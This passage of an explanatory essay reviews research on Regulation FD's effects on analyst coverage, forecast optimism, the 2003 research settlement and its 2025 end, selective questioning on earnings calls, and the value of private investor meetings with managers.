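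That figure depends heavily on the average for the size factor, which comes from six years that included a boom and a crash. If small stocks do not reliably earn more than big ones in the long run, the rise in *s* costs companies nothing. The crash could also have changed how small stocks moved together, regardless of what analysts did.

To address this last objection, Gomes and colleagues looked at small companies that had no analysts even before the rule and so had no selective disclosure to analysts to lose. Cost of capital did not change significantly for these companies, but it rose for small companies that had been covered, whether they lost every analyst or kept some. The comparison is sensible, although companies that no analyst covers are probably unusual in other ways. Companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and software, lost more coverage and had larger increases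 in cost of capital, which may be because their managers needed long private conversations to explain the business.

Other studies found different effects on the cost of capital. Leuz and Wysocki report that Duarte and colleagues (2008) found an increase for companies on NASDAQ but not for those on the New York Stock Exchange. Chen, Dhaliwal and Xie (2010) found a decrease for large and medium-sized companies and no significant change for small ones. The evidence that small companies lost analyst coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that their cost of capital rose.

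### Separating the rule from the crash

Almost all these studies have difficulty separating the effects of Regulation FD from those of other events. The rule applied to every US public company from the same day, so no ordinary US companies remained under the old rules for comparison. Around the same time, technology shares collapsed in 2000 and a recession followed. Enron and WorldCom failed after accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate reporting in 2002, and regulators reached a large settlement with investment banks over their research in 2003.

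The exchanges also switched to decimal prices in early 2001. Until then, most shares had traded in sixteenths of a dollar, so the gap between buying and selling prices could hardly be less than 6.25 cents; after the switch, it could be one cent. A comparison of trading costs in 1999 and 2002 would therefore show a large drop even if managers had kept giving analysts private information. Eleswarapu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing the last quarters of 1999 and 2000, but that left them only a few weeks of data under the rule.

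Several researchers have used foreign companies listed in the US as a comparison group, because the rule exempts them. The calculation is

effect of the rule = (US after − US before) − (foreign after − foreign before).

If price swings around results grew by three points at US companies and by two at foreign ones, only one point of the increase is attributed to the rule. Francis, Nanda and Wang (2006) used this kind of comparison to repeat earlier work on price swings and trading volume, and concluded that other events, not Regulation FD, had caused the changes. *A Re-examination of Information Flow in Financial Markets* used the same kind of comparison but found a temporary rise in volatility at US companies in the rule's first quarter and none at foreign ones, even after allowing for decimal prices.

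The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Leuz and Wysocki call that assumption tenuous, since several of the shocks were specific to the US. The dot-com crash, for example, affected a Californian software company differently from a foreign bank listed in New York. The ideal comparison would be between US companies that had been tipping off analysts and those that had not, but companies did not disclose which analysts they tipped.

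### Weighing the evidence

In *Regulation FD*, Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013) reviewed the accumulated research and concluded that the rule had largely achieved its purpose. They found that it had eliminated the information advantage of certain investors and analysts without leaving the average company's investors worse informed, but that the total amount of information had fallen at small and high-technology companies. This summarizes the studies fairly, and the difference by company size is consistent with both the missing public guidance and the lost coverage. However, a review cannot fix the difficulty, common to most of the studies, of separating the rule's effects from those of the crash, and this difficulty is greatest for high-technology companies.

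The best answer to that problem so far came from outside the US. Kitchens, Parham and Yung (2024), in *Is news really news?*, used the fact that the EU brought in similar rules in 2005, while Japan and Australia brought in none during the period they studied. They started from the economist Richard Roll's 1988 finding that the market explained almost the same share of a stock's movement on days with news about the company as on days without. This was puzzling because the market should explain less on news days, when the stock is also reacting to the news. Selective disclosure could be the reason, if people with private tips were moving prices on days without public news.

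After the rules took effect in the US (Regulation FD) and the EU (around 2005), the difference between quiet days and news days became about five times as large, and unusual trading on quiet days fell. This did not happen in Japan or Australia. The dot-com crash cannot explain the European change, which came years later. The move of news from print to the internet cannot explain the pattern either, because it reached all these markets. European companies also had to adopt international accounting standards in 2005, but Australian companies did so in the same year without the same effect on share prices.

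The European date raises a small doubt about the school-ties study. The UK was in the EU in 2005, so if Kitchens and colleagues are right that rules like Regulation FD arrived in the EU that year, the UK is a clean comparison only for the first few years after the US rule.

Kitchens and colleagues measured when information reached prices, not how much information there was, so their result supports the claim that the rule levelled access but does less to settle whether it chilled disclosure. *The Chilling Effect of Regulation FD*, a 2019 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, still described the rule's effect on companies' overall disclosure as unclear.

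Al Guindy, Naughton and Riordan asked whether companies held back from using Twitter until the SEC had clearly endorsed it as a way to comply with Regulation FD. Twitter suits the question because companies never had to use it, and earlier research had found that those that did benefited in the stock market. A company that stayed off Twitter for fear of breaking the rule would have been withholding information from the investors the rule was meant to help.

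There is also evidence that some people still get news early. *Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes a study that found unusual trading in the hour before companies published Regulation FD filings, especially at companies with more room to grow and less public information. Corporate insiders and large traders accounted for about half of the extra volume. Insiders don't need a tip, so their share points to insider trading more than to selective disclosure. The large traders' share is harder to explain without tips. Kitchens and colleagues found a large reduction in trading on private tips, which is consistent with some continuing. An hour's warning is very useful to a fund that can trade at once, but much less useful to a sell-side analyst, who has to write a report and get it to clients before the news is out.

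## Did analysts become more candid, and was Regulation FD the reason?

Analysts became less optimistic in the early 2000s, but Regulation FD was probably only a small part of the reason. They began cutting their buy ratings before the rule took effect. Their earnings forecasts lost most of their upward bias about two years after the rule took effect, when regulators were trying to free research from the influence of investment bankers. Equal access to information would not by itself have made analysts candid, because an analyst who no longer gets hints about earnings may have other reasons to please a company.

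### Buy and sell ratings since the 1990s

In the late 1990s analysts almost never told investors to sell. Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman (2006) followed the ratings of investment banks and brokerages from January 1996 to June 2003. At one point there were 35 buy ratings for every sell rating, according to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office. By June 2003 the ratio had fallen to 3 to 1.

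The table compares the SEC's figure for 1999 with later ones. The second row comes from CXO Advisory, which summarises investment research. The last two rows cover S&P 500 companies and come from Butters (2018) and Butters (2026), in *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*. The counts cover different companies, so small differences mean little.

| Date | Ratings counted | Buy | Sell | Buys per sell |
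|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | 27,700 analyst reports | Nearly 70% | Just under 1% | About 70 |
| After July 2002 | Lead underwriters and independent brokers | About 55% | About 5% | About 11 |
| September 2018 | S&P 500 companies | 52.6% | 5.7% | 9 |
| June 2026 | S&P 500 companies | 59.4% | 4.9% | 12 |

Sell ratings are still several times as common as in 1999, but buy ratings have been becoming more common again. In June 2026, the share of buy ratings was above its five-year average of 55.8%, and the share of sell ratings was below its average of 5.6%.

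Barber and colleagues found that buy ratings began to fall in mid-2000, a few months before Regulation FD took effect and two years before the rules on investment banking. Technology shares had already started to collapse by then, so some of the change was probably a response to the market. The ratio of 3 to 1 in June 2003 also came after three bad years for shares, when even analysts who wanted to please management would probably have become more pessimistic.

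Nobody knows what mix of ratings perfectly candid analysts would publish, since a buy is good advice if the share price is about to rise. Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues report in *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?* that since 2003 analysts have made extensive use of a "top pick" label for their favourites among the stocks they rate a buy. A portfolio of top picks beat its expected return by 17.6% a year, and the picks were more valuable to investors than ordinary buy ratings. An ordinary buy rating may therefore express only mild approval.

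### Optimism in earnings forecasts

Forecasts are easier to judge than ratings because the company eventually reports the actual figure. If analysts publish honest best estimates, their errors should roughly cancel out over many companies and years.

Herrmann, Hope and Thomas (2008) found some evidence that forecasts became less optimistic after Regulation FD, but they studied only internationally diversified companies. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, ran a broader test with about 1.6 million forecasts of 7,315 US companies' annual earnings for 1996 to 2006. The forecasts were made up to two years ahead, and those made furthest ahead are usually the most optimistic. They compared three periods, divided by the start of Regulation FD and the December 2002 announcement of a settlement between regulators and large investment banks.

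| When analysts made the forecasts | Average bias, as a share of the share price | Bias on a $30 share | Cases where the company made a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Regulation FD | 1.72% | 52 cents | 16% |
| Between Regulation FD and the settlement | 1.97% | 59 cents | 26% |
| After the settlement | 0.41% | 12 cents | 14% |

On these raw figures, forecasts did not become less optimistic under Regulation FD. The small increase could be chance. Mohanram and Sunder had also found more optimism in quarterly forecasts after the rule, and blamed the 2001 recession. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri therefore estimated a model of the form

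forecast bias = *a* + *b* × after Regulation FD + *c* × after settlement + controls.

"After Regulation FD" covers only the middle period, so both *b* and *c* measure the change from the years before the rule. The controls include economic growth, the analyst's experience, company size, and whether the company reported a loss or a fall in earnings. The estimates were −0.24 percentage points for *b*, or about 7 cents on a $30 share, and −0.96 points for *c*, or about 29 cents. The further fall in the settlement period was therefore 0.72 points, three times the fall after Regulation FD.

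The smaller estimate depends heavily on the controls. In the model, a loss adds 5.40 points to the measured bias and a fall in earnings adds 2.40. Between the first two periods, the share of loss-making cases rose by 10 percentage points and the share with falling earnings by 8. Together these changes would raise the expected bias by about 0.73 points, three times the estimated effect of Regulation FD. A modest error in the adjustment for bad years could therefore eliminate the estimated effect.

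Even so, the fall in optimism was concentrated where access should matter most, among smaller companies and those with few analysts. This fits Lim's argument that analysts flatter managers most when outsiders know little about the company. The main result also held when Hovakimian and Saenyasiri kept only analysts who had forecast the same company's earnings in all three periods, so it did not come from pessimists replacing optimists. But optimism fell significantly after Regulation FD in only 6 of 12 business sectors, compared with 9 after the settlement.

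Ratings also provide some evidence. Barniv, Hope and colleagues (2008), in *Do Analysts Practice What They Preach and Should Investors Listen?*, asked whether analysts recommended the stocks that looked cheap on their own earnings forecasts. If their forecasts imply that a stock trading at $30 is worth $36, they should rate it a buy. Before Regulation FD, they tended to favour stocks that looked expensive instead. According to GAO, this tendency weakened after the rule and reversed only after the reforms of 2002 and 2003. The collapse in technology stocks may explain part of the first improvement, because many of the most expensive stocks that analysts had favoured were in that sector.

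### Other reasons for optimism

Analysts had reasons to be optimistic that had little to do with access, the best known being investment banking. When a company sells new shares, it pays a bank to underwrite them, which means arranging the sale and usually guaranteeing it. A favourable analyst helps the bank win that business and then helps support the share price.

Lin and McNichols (1998) and Michaely and Womack (1999) compared analysts whose employers had underwritten a company's shares with analysts whose employers had not. The underwriters' analysts gave more favourable recommendations, but those recommendations performed the same or worse. Michaely and Womack found that after a company's initial public offering, buy recommendations from its underwriter's analysts did worse than those from other analysts, both when they were issued and in the following months. If closeness to the company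 had given the underwriters' analysts better information, their buy recommendations should have done better.

The underwriters' analysts might still have meant what they wrote, since a bank is more likely to work with a company its analyst admires. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, tested this by comparing analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts. An analyst who thinks too well of a company should be too optimistic in both. From 1993 to 2002, 69% of recommendations from underwriters' analysts were above the consensus, compared with 54% of other analysts' recommendations. But the underwriters' analysts made lower earnings forecasts on average, and those who gave the most favourable ratings tended to make the lowest forecasts. Just before results, underwriters' analysts were also more likely to issue forecasts low enough for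 the company to beat.

This combination is hard to explain as sincere enthusiasm. Malmendier and Shanthikumar suggest that analysts were writing for two audiences. Small investors followed the ratings, while large investors discounted them and reacted to the forecasts, where distortions were easier to catch. An analyst could therefore stop inflating forecasts and still publish a flattering rating. Banking ties also seem to have encouraged analysts to make low forecasts, rather than high ones, shortly before companies reported results. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok concluded that analysts who wanted banking clients in the 1990s adjusted their forecasts to help companies avoid disappointments (*Analysts' Conflict of Interest and Biases in Earnings Forecasts*, 2007).

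Investment banking interests probably inflated analysts' ratings most just before Regulation FD. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that the effect was especially strong during the late-1990s boom, although share prices and trading volumes suggested that investors allowed for it. Banks had fewer deals to win after the boom ended, so this source of optimism could have weakened without any new rule.

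Trading commissions create a similar incentive. Any client can act on a buy recommendation, but a sell mainly interests those who already own the stock, since many investors can't or won't sell short (borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less). Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) found that analysts were more optimistic at brokerages that did no underwriting than at firms that funded research from both underwriting and trading. They attributed at least part of analysts' optimism to the wish to generate trades. Jackson (2005), cited by Hovakimian and Saenyasiri, found in Australian data that optimistic analysts brought their brokerages more trading. Ke and Yu found that the favoured forecast pattern benefited analysts just as much at brokerages without banking business, which could be explained by either trading commissions or access to management.

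Optimism can arise even when no analyst shades a report. McNichols and O'Brien (1997) argued that analysts tend to cover companies they like and drop those they don't. Suppose the sixth analyst covering Larkfield, who forecasts earnings of $1.70 when the other five average $2.10, decides the company isn't worth the time and drops it. The consensus rises from $2.03 to $2.10, although nobody has changed a forecast. A rule against selective disclosure would not stop this, and might make it worse if losing private information leads analysts to drop the companies they like least.

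### The research rules of 2002 and the settlement of 2003

Regulators responded to the banking conflict with new rules and a large enforcement case. In May 2002 the SEC approved research rules from the industry's two main self-regulators, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange. NASD Rule 2711, most of which took effect that July, barred investment bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports. It also barred firms from offering favourable research to win banking business and from paying analysts for specific deals. From 2003, analysts also had to certify that their reports reflected their own views.

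Meanwhile, state and federal investigators were examining how bankers had influenced research. Ten banks agreed to settle in December 2002 and signed the final terms, known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement, in April 2003. They paid more than $1.4 billion, and two more banks settled on similar terms in 2004. The banks had to house analysts and bankers separately and put a firewall between the two departments, with limited exceptions. They also had to keep banking revenue out of analysts' pay and give bankers no say in which companies analysts covered. For several years, they had to supply customers with research from independent firms.

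Ratings changed most at the banks under investigation. According to GAO, Barber and colleagues found that buy ratings fell more sharply at the settlement banks than elsewhere after Rule 2711. Guan, Lu and Wong (2011) found that these banks' analysts also became less favourable than other analysts covering the same stocks.

In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) examined whether banking ties still predicted a favourable rating. Before the reforms, analysts whose employers had recently underwritten a company's shares were more likely than others to rate it a buy. Afterwards that difference largely disappeared, but these analysts remained less likely than others to issue a hold or sell.

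Many brokerages replaced five rating categories with three at about the same time. Their analysts had to rate every stock again, which makes it hard to tell a change of opinion from a change of labels. Kadan and colleagues found that favourable ratings became rarer and more informative, so the labels had probably gained some meaning. A study of Rule 2711 by Chen and Chen (2009) also supports a partial improvement. After the rule, the link between ratings and two measures of banking conflict weakened by 30 to 45 per cent but did not disappear, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010).

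### Separating these reforms from Regulation FD

Rule 2711 followed Regulation FD by only 21 months, so dates alone cannot establish how much each one did. Some comparisons still help.

Regulation FD was in force throughout Kadan and colleagues' study, whose "before" period ran from November 2000 to August 2002, so its arrival cannot explain why the link between underwriting and buy ratings faded. Regulation FD also restricts companies, and a manager at Larkfield had to follow it whether the analyst on the phone worked for a settlement bank or a small brokerage. A larger fall in buy ratings at the settlement banks is therefore much easier to attribute to the investigation and the terms that followed.

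Forecasts are more puzzling, because Hovakimian and Saenyasiri found that optimism fell by the same amount at settlement banks and other firms. They suggest that other firms feared being investigated next, and that analysts hoping to move to a big bank no longer expected optimism to help. The research rules also covered the whole industry. But a general economic recovery that analysts had not expected would also produce an equal fall everywhere, and the controls for economic growth may not remove all of that effect. The median bias had almost disappeared once before, in forecasts for 2000, when it was 0.1% of the share price, but it was 1.2% a year later.

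A later study found that forecast quality had declined again. Financial Advisor's *Analyst Crackdown Did Nothing to Improve Earnings Forecasts* reports that the researchers wondered whether analysts had become lazy once attention moved elsewhere, or whether companies were disclosing too little. If analysts had improved their forecasts because they feared investigation, one would expect some of that improvement to disappear as the fear subsided.

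The SEC's defeat in the Siebel case in September 2005 allows another rough check, because managers shared more private information afterward. If the fear of losing such information had been a major cause of optimism, forecasts should have become more optimistic again. In Hovakimian and Saenyasiri's data, the median bias was zero in both 2005 and 2006, and the average fell from 0.5% of the share price to 0.3%. One year is a short test and the increase in private information was small, so Regulation FD may still have had some effect, but it does not look like the main reason forecasts had become less optimistic.

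The best evidence that Regulation FD made analysts more candid is therefore that its apparent effect was concentrated among small and thinly covered companies. The banking reforms had no such pattern, which suggests a different cause. But small companies also lost many of their analysts after Regulation FD, and those who left may have been the ones with unusual views. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri's check for changes in the sample supports their overall result, but they did not report it separately for small companies.

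### The end of the settlement

The settlement's drafters expected regulators to replace its terms eventually with industry-wide rules. A court removed some of the terms in 2010. In 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which had taken over from NASD, replaced Rule 2711 with Rule 2241. The banks asked in June and December 2025 to be released from the remaining terms, and on December 5 the SEC consented, saying the change was in the public interest. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, says in *Time to Move On* that the federal court in New York has since approved it.

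The banks argued they had to follow two sets of rules for the same problem while their competitors followed one. The settlement barred most direct contact between bankers and analysts, including some that seems harmless. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, for example, a banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public research call or listen silently to an analyst's call with company management.

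Strict separation can also make research worse. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Security Analysts and Regulatory Reform* (2006) describes a model by Chen and Marquez in which a barrier helps when the bank wants only flattering reports, because it makes it harder to reward an analyst for bias. If the bank also wants accurate research for its own use, the barrier can make research worse, because the bank has to spend part of the analyst's incentive pay on information it could otherwise have had for free and has less left to reward accuracy. Talented analysts may leave, too. The share of star analysts leaving investment banks rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% afterwards, according to research published by the Cato Institute.

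Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC when it adopted Regulation FD, objected to ending the settlement in a *Wall Street Journal* article on December 21, 2025. He was particularly concerned about losing the requirement for a chaperone when bankers and analysts talked. Cook replied that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 other firms and still requires barriers between research and banking. He also pointed to a proposed share offering in 2014, when analysts at settlement banks and at other firms improperly helped solicit the business. FINRA punished them under its own rules.

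That example shows that the settlement didn't prevent every abuse, but not how many it did prevent. Cook adds that regulators brought none of their later research cases under the settlement, which could mean that it was unnecessary or that the banks obeyed it. Unequal treatment alone doesn't justify removing the stricter terms, because the SEC could instead extend them to everyone, as GAO recommended it consider in 2012. The looser rule relies on brokerages to manage the conflict without those terms, which is risky when buy ratings are already rising.

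Rule 2241 still protects analysts from their employers. A brokerage must forbid its bankers and other staff from retaliating against an analyst whose unfavourable report might hurt the firm's business. It may not promise a company a good rating to win work, and it may show the company parts of a draft report only to check facts. The rule also requires brokerages to identify and manage other material conflicts, which could include an analyst's need to stay on good terms with the managers of companies they cover.

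But FINRA regulates brokerages, not the companies their analysts cover. If Reyes downgraded Larkfield, Reyes's employer would break the rule by cutting Reyes's bonus in retaliation, but neither Larkfield nor the brokerage would break it if Larkfield's finance chief stopped returning Reyes's calls.

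## What access can companies still give or withhold?

US companies still decide who can question their managers in public and who can meet them in private, and both kinds of access remain valuable. On earnings calls, analysts who rate the company favourably are more likely to get a question. Analysts and investors still seem to learn useful things in private meetings, mostly without anyone breaking Regulation FD. Companies sometimes take questions from critics, and those that do so regularly seem to gain credibility.

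### Who gets to ask a question on an earnings call

Most earnings calls are now open to any listener, but the company chooses who asks questions. *Playing Favorites* (Cohen, Lou and Malloy, 2013), a working paper later published as *Casting Conference Calls*, describes the process based on information from InterCall, which ran more than 85% of the quarterly calls of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies. Many companies watch a screen that lists each caller and their employer and flags those who want to ask a question. The people watching usually include a top executive, the head of investor relations and a lawyer. They tell the operator over a private line whom to call on next and decide when to stop taking questions. Listeners hear only the operator introducing the next questioner, so they cannot tell who else was waiting.

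Companies also try to find out what analysts will ask. Of the investor-relations officers surveyed by Brown and colleagues, 88% said it was at least somewhat important that analysts give them an idea of the questions to expect. Officers draft answers to likely questions and rehearse the call. Some fund managers don't want competitors to know which stocks interest them, so they text their questions to an analyst, who asks them as if they were the analyst's own. An analyst who never gets to ask a question on the call is of little use to these clients.

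Managers appear to use their control of the question queue on earnings calls to favour analysts who like the stock. *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (Mayew, 2008) used transcripts from after Regulation FD and found that analysts with more favourable ratings were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company became less likely to ask one, relative to those who changed their ratings in other ways, but only if they lacked prestige. A well-known analyst who downgraded Larkfield Pumps would probably still get to ask a question, perhaps because too many investors would notice if the company didn't call on that analyst.

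Cohen and colleagues found the same preference in US calls from 2003 to 2015. About ten analysts covered the average company, and fewer than four of them got to ask a question. On a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), a rating one point higher raised an analyst's chance of asking by about 6 percentage points, from an average of 38%. This was true among analysts covering the same company in the same quarter and for a single analyst across different companies, so the favoured analysts were not just more talkative.

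The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody outside the companies knows which analysts wanted to ask questions. Cohen and colleagues assumed that every analyst covering a company was listening, and neither InterCall nor the companies would give them the full list of participants. An analyst who has given up on a stock may not join the queue. Flam, Green and colleagues (2023), who studied analysts from ethnic minorities, found signs that the analysts' choices and the managers' choices both affected how often these analysts took part.

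Being able to ask a question on a call seems to help analysts. Cohen and colleagues find that analysts who asked one became more accurate afterward. In *Do Analysts and Their Employers Value Access to Management?*, Cen, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied brokerages that closed and put all their analysts out of work at once. Analysts who had often been among the first to ask questions did better in the job market than their colleagues. Cen and colleagues attribute this partly to connections with managers and partly to skills that the usual performance measures miss. *Ties That Bind* finds that analysts who once worked at the same firm as a company's executives are more likely to be called on first, and that their brokerages earn more trading commissions on the stocks these analysts cover.

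In the best-known complaint about being shut out, Colin Gillis, a BGC Partners analyst who was bearish on Amazon, told the *Seattle Times* in April 2013 that he did not get to ask a question on the company's earnings call. Three months later, Cohen and colleagues note, Amazon missed analysts' forecasts for both earnings and revenue and lowered its guidance. The story is suggestive, but most analysts on an average call don't get to ask a question, so one analyst's exclusion could have an innocent explanation. Amazon has also taken blunt questions. Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS’ standing*, describes a July 2025 call on which Jassy answered one from a Morgan Stanley analyst with a long defence of the company's cloud business.

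### What happened after companies called on friendly analysts

Cohen and colleagues called the practice of choosing friendly questioners "casting". They measured it by comparing analysts' average ratings over the year before the call:

casting gap = average rating of analysts who asked − average rating of analysts who did not.

Suppose three analysts rate Larkfield a buy (4 points), two rate it a hold (3) and one rates it a sell (2). If only the three with buy ratings get to ask questions, their average rating is 4.00 and the others' average is 2.67, a gap of 1.33 points. If one analyst with each rating asks, the averages are 3.00 and 3.67, a gap of −0.67. The average gap on US calls was 0.15 points.

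Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap, is one of the paper's examples. Eleven analysts covered the company in April 2007, but on that quarter's call it took questions only from a few who rated its stock particularly highly. Those analysts joked with the chief executive and asked little about the next quarter. In July the company missed expectations and reported negative free cash flow after 20 positive quarters, and its shares fell 7%.

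Companies with more reason to avoid hard questions had larger gaps. The gap was 20% larger when a company exactly met the consensus forecast or beat it by one cent, which can be a sign that managers stretched the accounts. It was also larger when more of a company's profit depended on managers' accounting judgements. After a call with a large gap, the company was more likely to issue shares in the following quarter, and insiders were more likely to sell theirs, but these differences were small. When the gap was one standard deviation larger, a share issue was 6% more likely than usual and insider selling was 3% more likely.

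The paper's most striking result came from a hypothetical portfolio that, around the time of companies' next calls, bought shares in those that had not cast their previous calls and sold short those that had. It beat its expected return by 1.29 to 1.49 percentage points a month, or roughly 15 to 18% a year. Most of the losses at casting companies came around later calls on which they had stopped casting, as one would expect if they had been hiding bad news that then came out. The effect was much smaller for a typical company. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap lowered the share-price reaction to the next results by about 0.16 percentage points, from an average of 0.40%.

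To check whether managers or analysts were responsible, Cohen and colleagues looked for calls that ended with a statement that no more questions were waiting, as 25 to 30% did. Managers had apparently turned nobody away on those calls, and a large gap reliably predicted poor returns only on the other calls. This is good evidence that managers' choices matter, although companies that run out of questioners may differ in other ways from companies that run out of time.

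Cohen and colleagues suggest that 17 to 22% of companies practise casting in a given quarter, but the share that deliberately choose friendly questioners could be much smaller. They count companies with a gap above 0.6, which is one standard deviation above zero. If companies picked questioners at random and the gaps followed a bell curve with the same spread, about 16% would exceed that threshold by chance. Cohen and colleagues also found a similar preference for favourable analysts in the UK, Canada, France and Japan.

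### When managers take questions from critics

Flake (2025), in *To Interact or Not?*, agrees that managers give priority to favourable analysts on earnings calls, which encourages analysts to be optimistic. But he also finds that managers frequently take questions from unfavourable analysts, and do so more often when circumstances force them to.

Companies benefited from these exchanges even when they had little choice about them. Unfavourable analysts became less negative after speaking to managers. Share prices also reacted more strongly to forecasts from managers who regularly took critics' questions, which suggests that investors found these managers more believable. Flake's dissertation, *Why Do Managers Interact with Unfavorable Analysts during Earnings Calls?* (2023), an earlier version of the research, also found that share prices moved more, up or down, around results when critics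 got to ask questions.

Flake also tested what happens when a company restates its accounts. Investors start to worry about the accounts of similar companies, and those companies' shares fall too. Flake found that they fell less if managers had made a habit of answering critics. The managers could not have timed that habit to coincide with a competitor's restatement, which makes the result more convincing. But companies with clean accounts have less to fear from critics' questions, so their managers may answer more of them. Investors might have been reacting to the quality of the accounts rather than the managers' openness.

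It is unclear why critics become less negative after they get to ask a question. The manager may have answered a reasonable worry well, in which case the analyst should be less negative. The analyst may also be hoping to ask another question next quarter, and only that would be a problem for the analyst's clients. Either way, answering a critic looks more attractive to the company than shutting the critic out.

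### Conferences and private calls

Brokerages run conferences where companies present to investors, answer questions and often hold small private meetings with the brokerage's clients. The host's analyst may chair these sessions and meet executives at dinner or over a round of golf, while analysts from other brokerages rarely attend. *Access to management and the informativeness of analyst research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014) used this difference to test whether access still helped analysts after Regulation FD. The study covered 2,749 conferences hosted by 107 brokerages from 2004 to 2010, where more than 4,000 companies presented.

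A company's shares rose 1.09 percentage points more over two days when the upgrade came from a brokerage that had hosted the company at a conference than when it came from another brokerage. Downgrades by hosts produced a similarly larger fall. Much of this difference arose because hosts tend to be bigger brokerages and to rate smaller companies. After adjusting for such factors, Green and colleagues still found a difference of about 0.4 points, and about 0.8 in the three months after a conference. The effect also grew with the number of times a brokerage had hosted the company.

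An analyst who knows a company well might write better research on it and also be more eager to invite it to a conference. Green and colleagues therefore compared the same analyst's ratings of the same company at two employers, only one of which hosted the company. Rating changes moved the price by 0.66 points more when the analyst worked for the host. Only about 870 rating changes allowed this comparison, but it is the most convincing one in the study because the analyst's skill and knowledge of the company are mostly the same at both employers. In the three months after a conference, earnings forecasts by the hosts' analysts were also 5% more accurate than those by other analysts.

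Using one company's log, Soltes found little gain in accuracy after private contact. But a single company may have too few contacts to reveal an average gain of 5%, and this one may have been unusually careful, so Green and colleagues' result is probably a better guide to the whole market.

Green and colleagues found no significant evidence that hosts' forecasts for the companies they invited were more optimistic than other analysts'. In the three months after a conference, hosts made slightly more downgrades (1,329) than upgrades (1,195), but none repeated a strong-sell rating. Green and colleagues suggest that companies with such ratings are less likely to take part in conferences. The companies may stay away, or analysts may not invite companies they think their clients should sell.

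The evidence on road shows is less reassuring. According to *The benefits of access* (Becht, Franks and Wagner, 2026), Bradley, Jame and Williams (2022) found that investors traded profitably around these meetings and that the analysts who arranged them seemed to bias their published opinions of the companies in return. Managers have to do more for a road show than for a conference, so an analyst may have more to lose by offending them.

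Some private calls take place at a sensitive time, after a company has published its results but before the public earnings call. About 40% of the officers surveyed by Brown and colleagues said private calls during this gap were at least somewhat important, and some said the calls helped managers prepare for the public one. The analysts on these calls may benefit too. In *Why Don't Analysts Always Value Earnings Conference Calls?*, Basu and Xiang (2020) were surprised to find that analysts' forecasts did not become more accurate around public earnings calls. They attribute this to some analysts having already received private information, which left them less to learn from the call.

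### What investors gain from meeting managers

Analysts arrange many of the meetings between managers and investors, so the value of these meetings helps show what an analyst loses when a company stops cooperating. *What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) compares institutional investors' trades with records of their one-to-one meetings with a medium-sized company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The company's records cover 935 meetings with 340 investors between November 2004 and March 2010. The chief executive attended 831 of the meetings.

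The company said it did not turn institutional investors away, but it decided whether to see them immediately or in several months. More than half of the investors had only one meeting, while seven had at least 15. Investors who traded heavily were much more likely to get a meeting than those who rarely traded, as one would expect if brokerages used the meetings they arranged to reward clients who brought them commissions.

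Investors who met managers in the same quarter tended to trade in the same direction as one another, and their trades predicted the share price. When they increased their average holdings by one standard deviation more than usual, the company's return the following month was 4.2 percentage points higher. Trades by investors who had met managers only in other quarters did not predict returns. General skill therefore cannot explain the result, because skilled investors would have traded well in every quarter.

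The meetings may not explain why these investors traded well. An investor may ask for a meeting after discovering something interesting elsewhere, and would then have traded well without the meeting. Solomon and Soltes found similar results for meetings at conferences, whose dates the investors did not choose, but investors can still decide whether to attend. All the records came from one company, so the effect may be larger or smaller at others.

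A much larger set of records comes from Standard Life Investments, a British asset manager that gave Becht and colleagues its staff's accounts of about 4,700 meetings with companies between 2007 and 2015. The firm's trades did better when they followed meetings. A hypothetical portfolio that bought the shares the firm bought most heavily after meetings and bet against those it sold most heavily earned 1.80 percentage points a month more than its risk would justify, compared with 0.49 points for a similar portfolio of trades without meetings. The firm's actual gains were modest because its funds changed their holdings gradually. Over the six days beginning with a fund manager's meeting, the gain was at most about 0.19% of the position.

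### How a private conversation can be valuable and legal

Becht and colleagues used GPT-4, an AI language model, to search notes from these meetings for material nonpublic information. It rated 98% of the meetings as not at all likely to have included any. The researchers then read the notes on the roughly 1% of meetings that looked most suspicious and removed several false alarms, including one in which a fund manager had used "bribe" loosely to describe a business incentive. They confirmed 17 cases, or 0.4% of all meetings, and found that the fund managers did not trade while they held the information.

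This figure is probably too low, though it is hard to say by how much. A fund manager who heard something improper would have good reason not to write it down. Notes were available for only 68% of the fund managers' meetings, and the asset manager had the right to comment on drafts of the study. The records also come from the UK, where the law on inside information is in some respects stricter than in the US. Even so, leaked secrets are unlikely to explain why the meetings were useful, because the trades that followed were based on other kinds of information.

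About two-thirds of the information in the notes was "soft", meaning impressions and explanations that the listener has to interpret. In December 2015, for example, one of the asset manager's governance specialists met the chairman of Carillion, a construction company. The specialist described him in the notes as cheerful, busy and rather vague about the company's prospects, and wrote that he did not seem to be supervising the chief executive very closely. Two weeks later the asset manager's own analyst cut Carillion from hold to sell, and most of its funds that held the shares began selling. Carillion collapsed in January 2018. The chairman had disclosed no secret figures, but an investor who was not in the room could not have formed the same impression of him.

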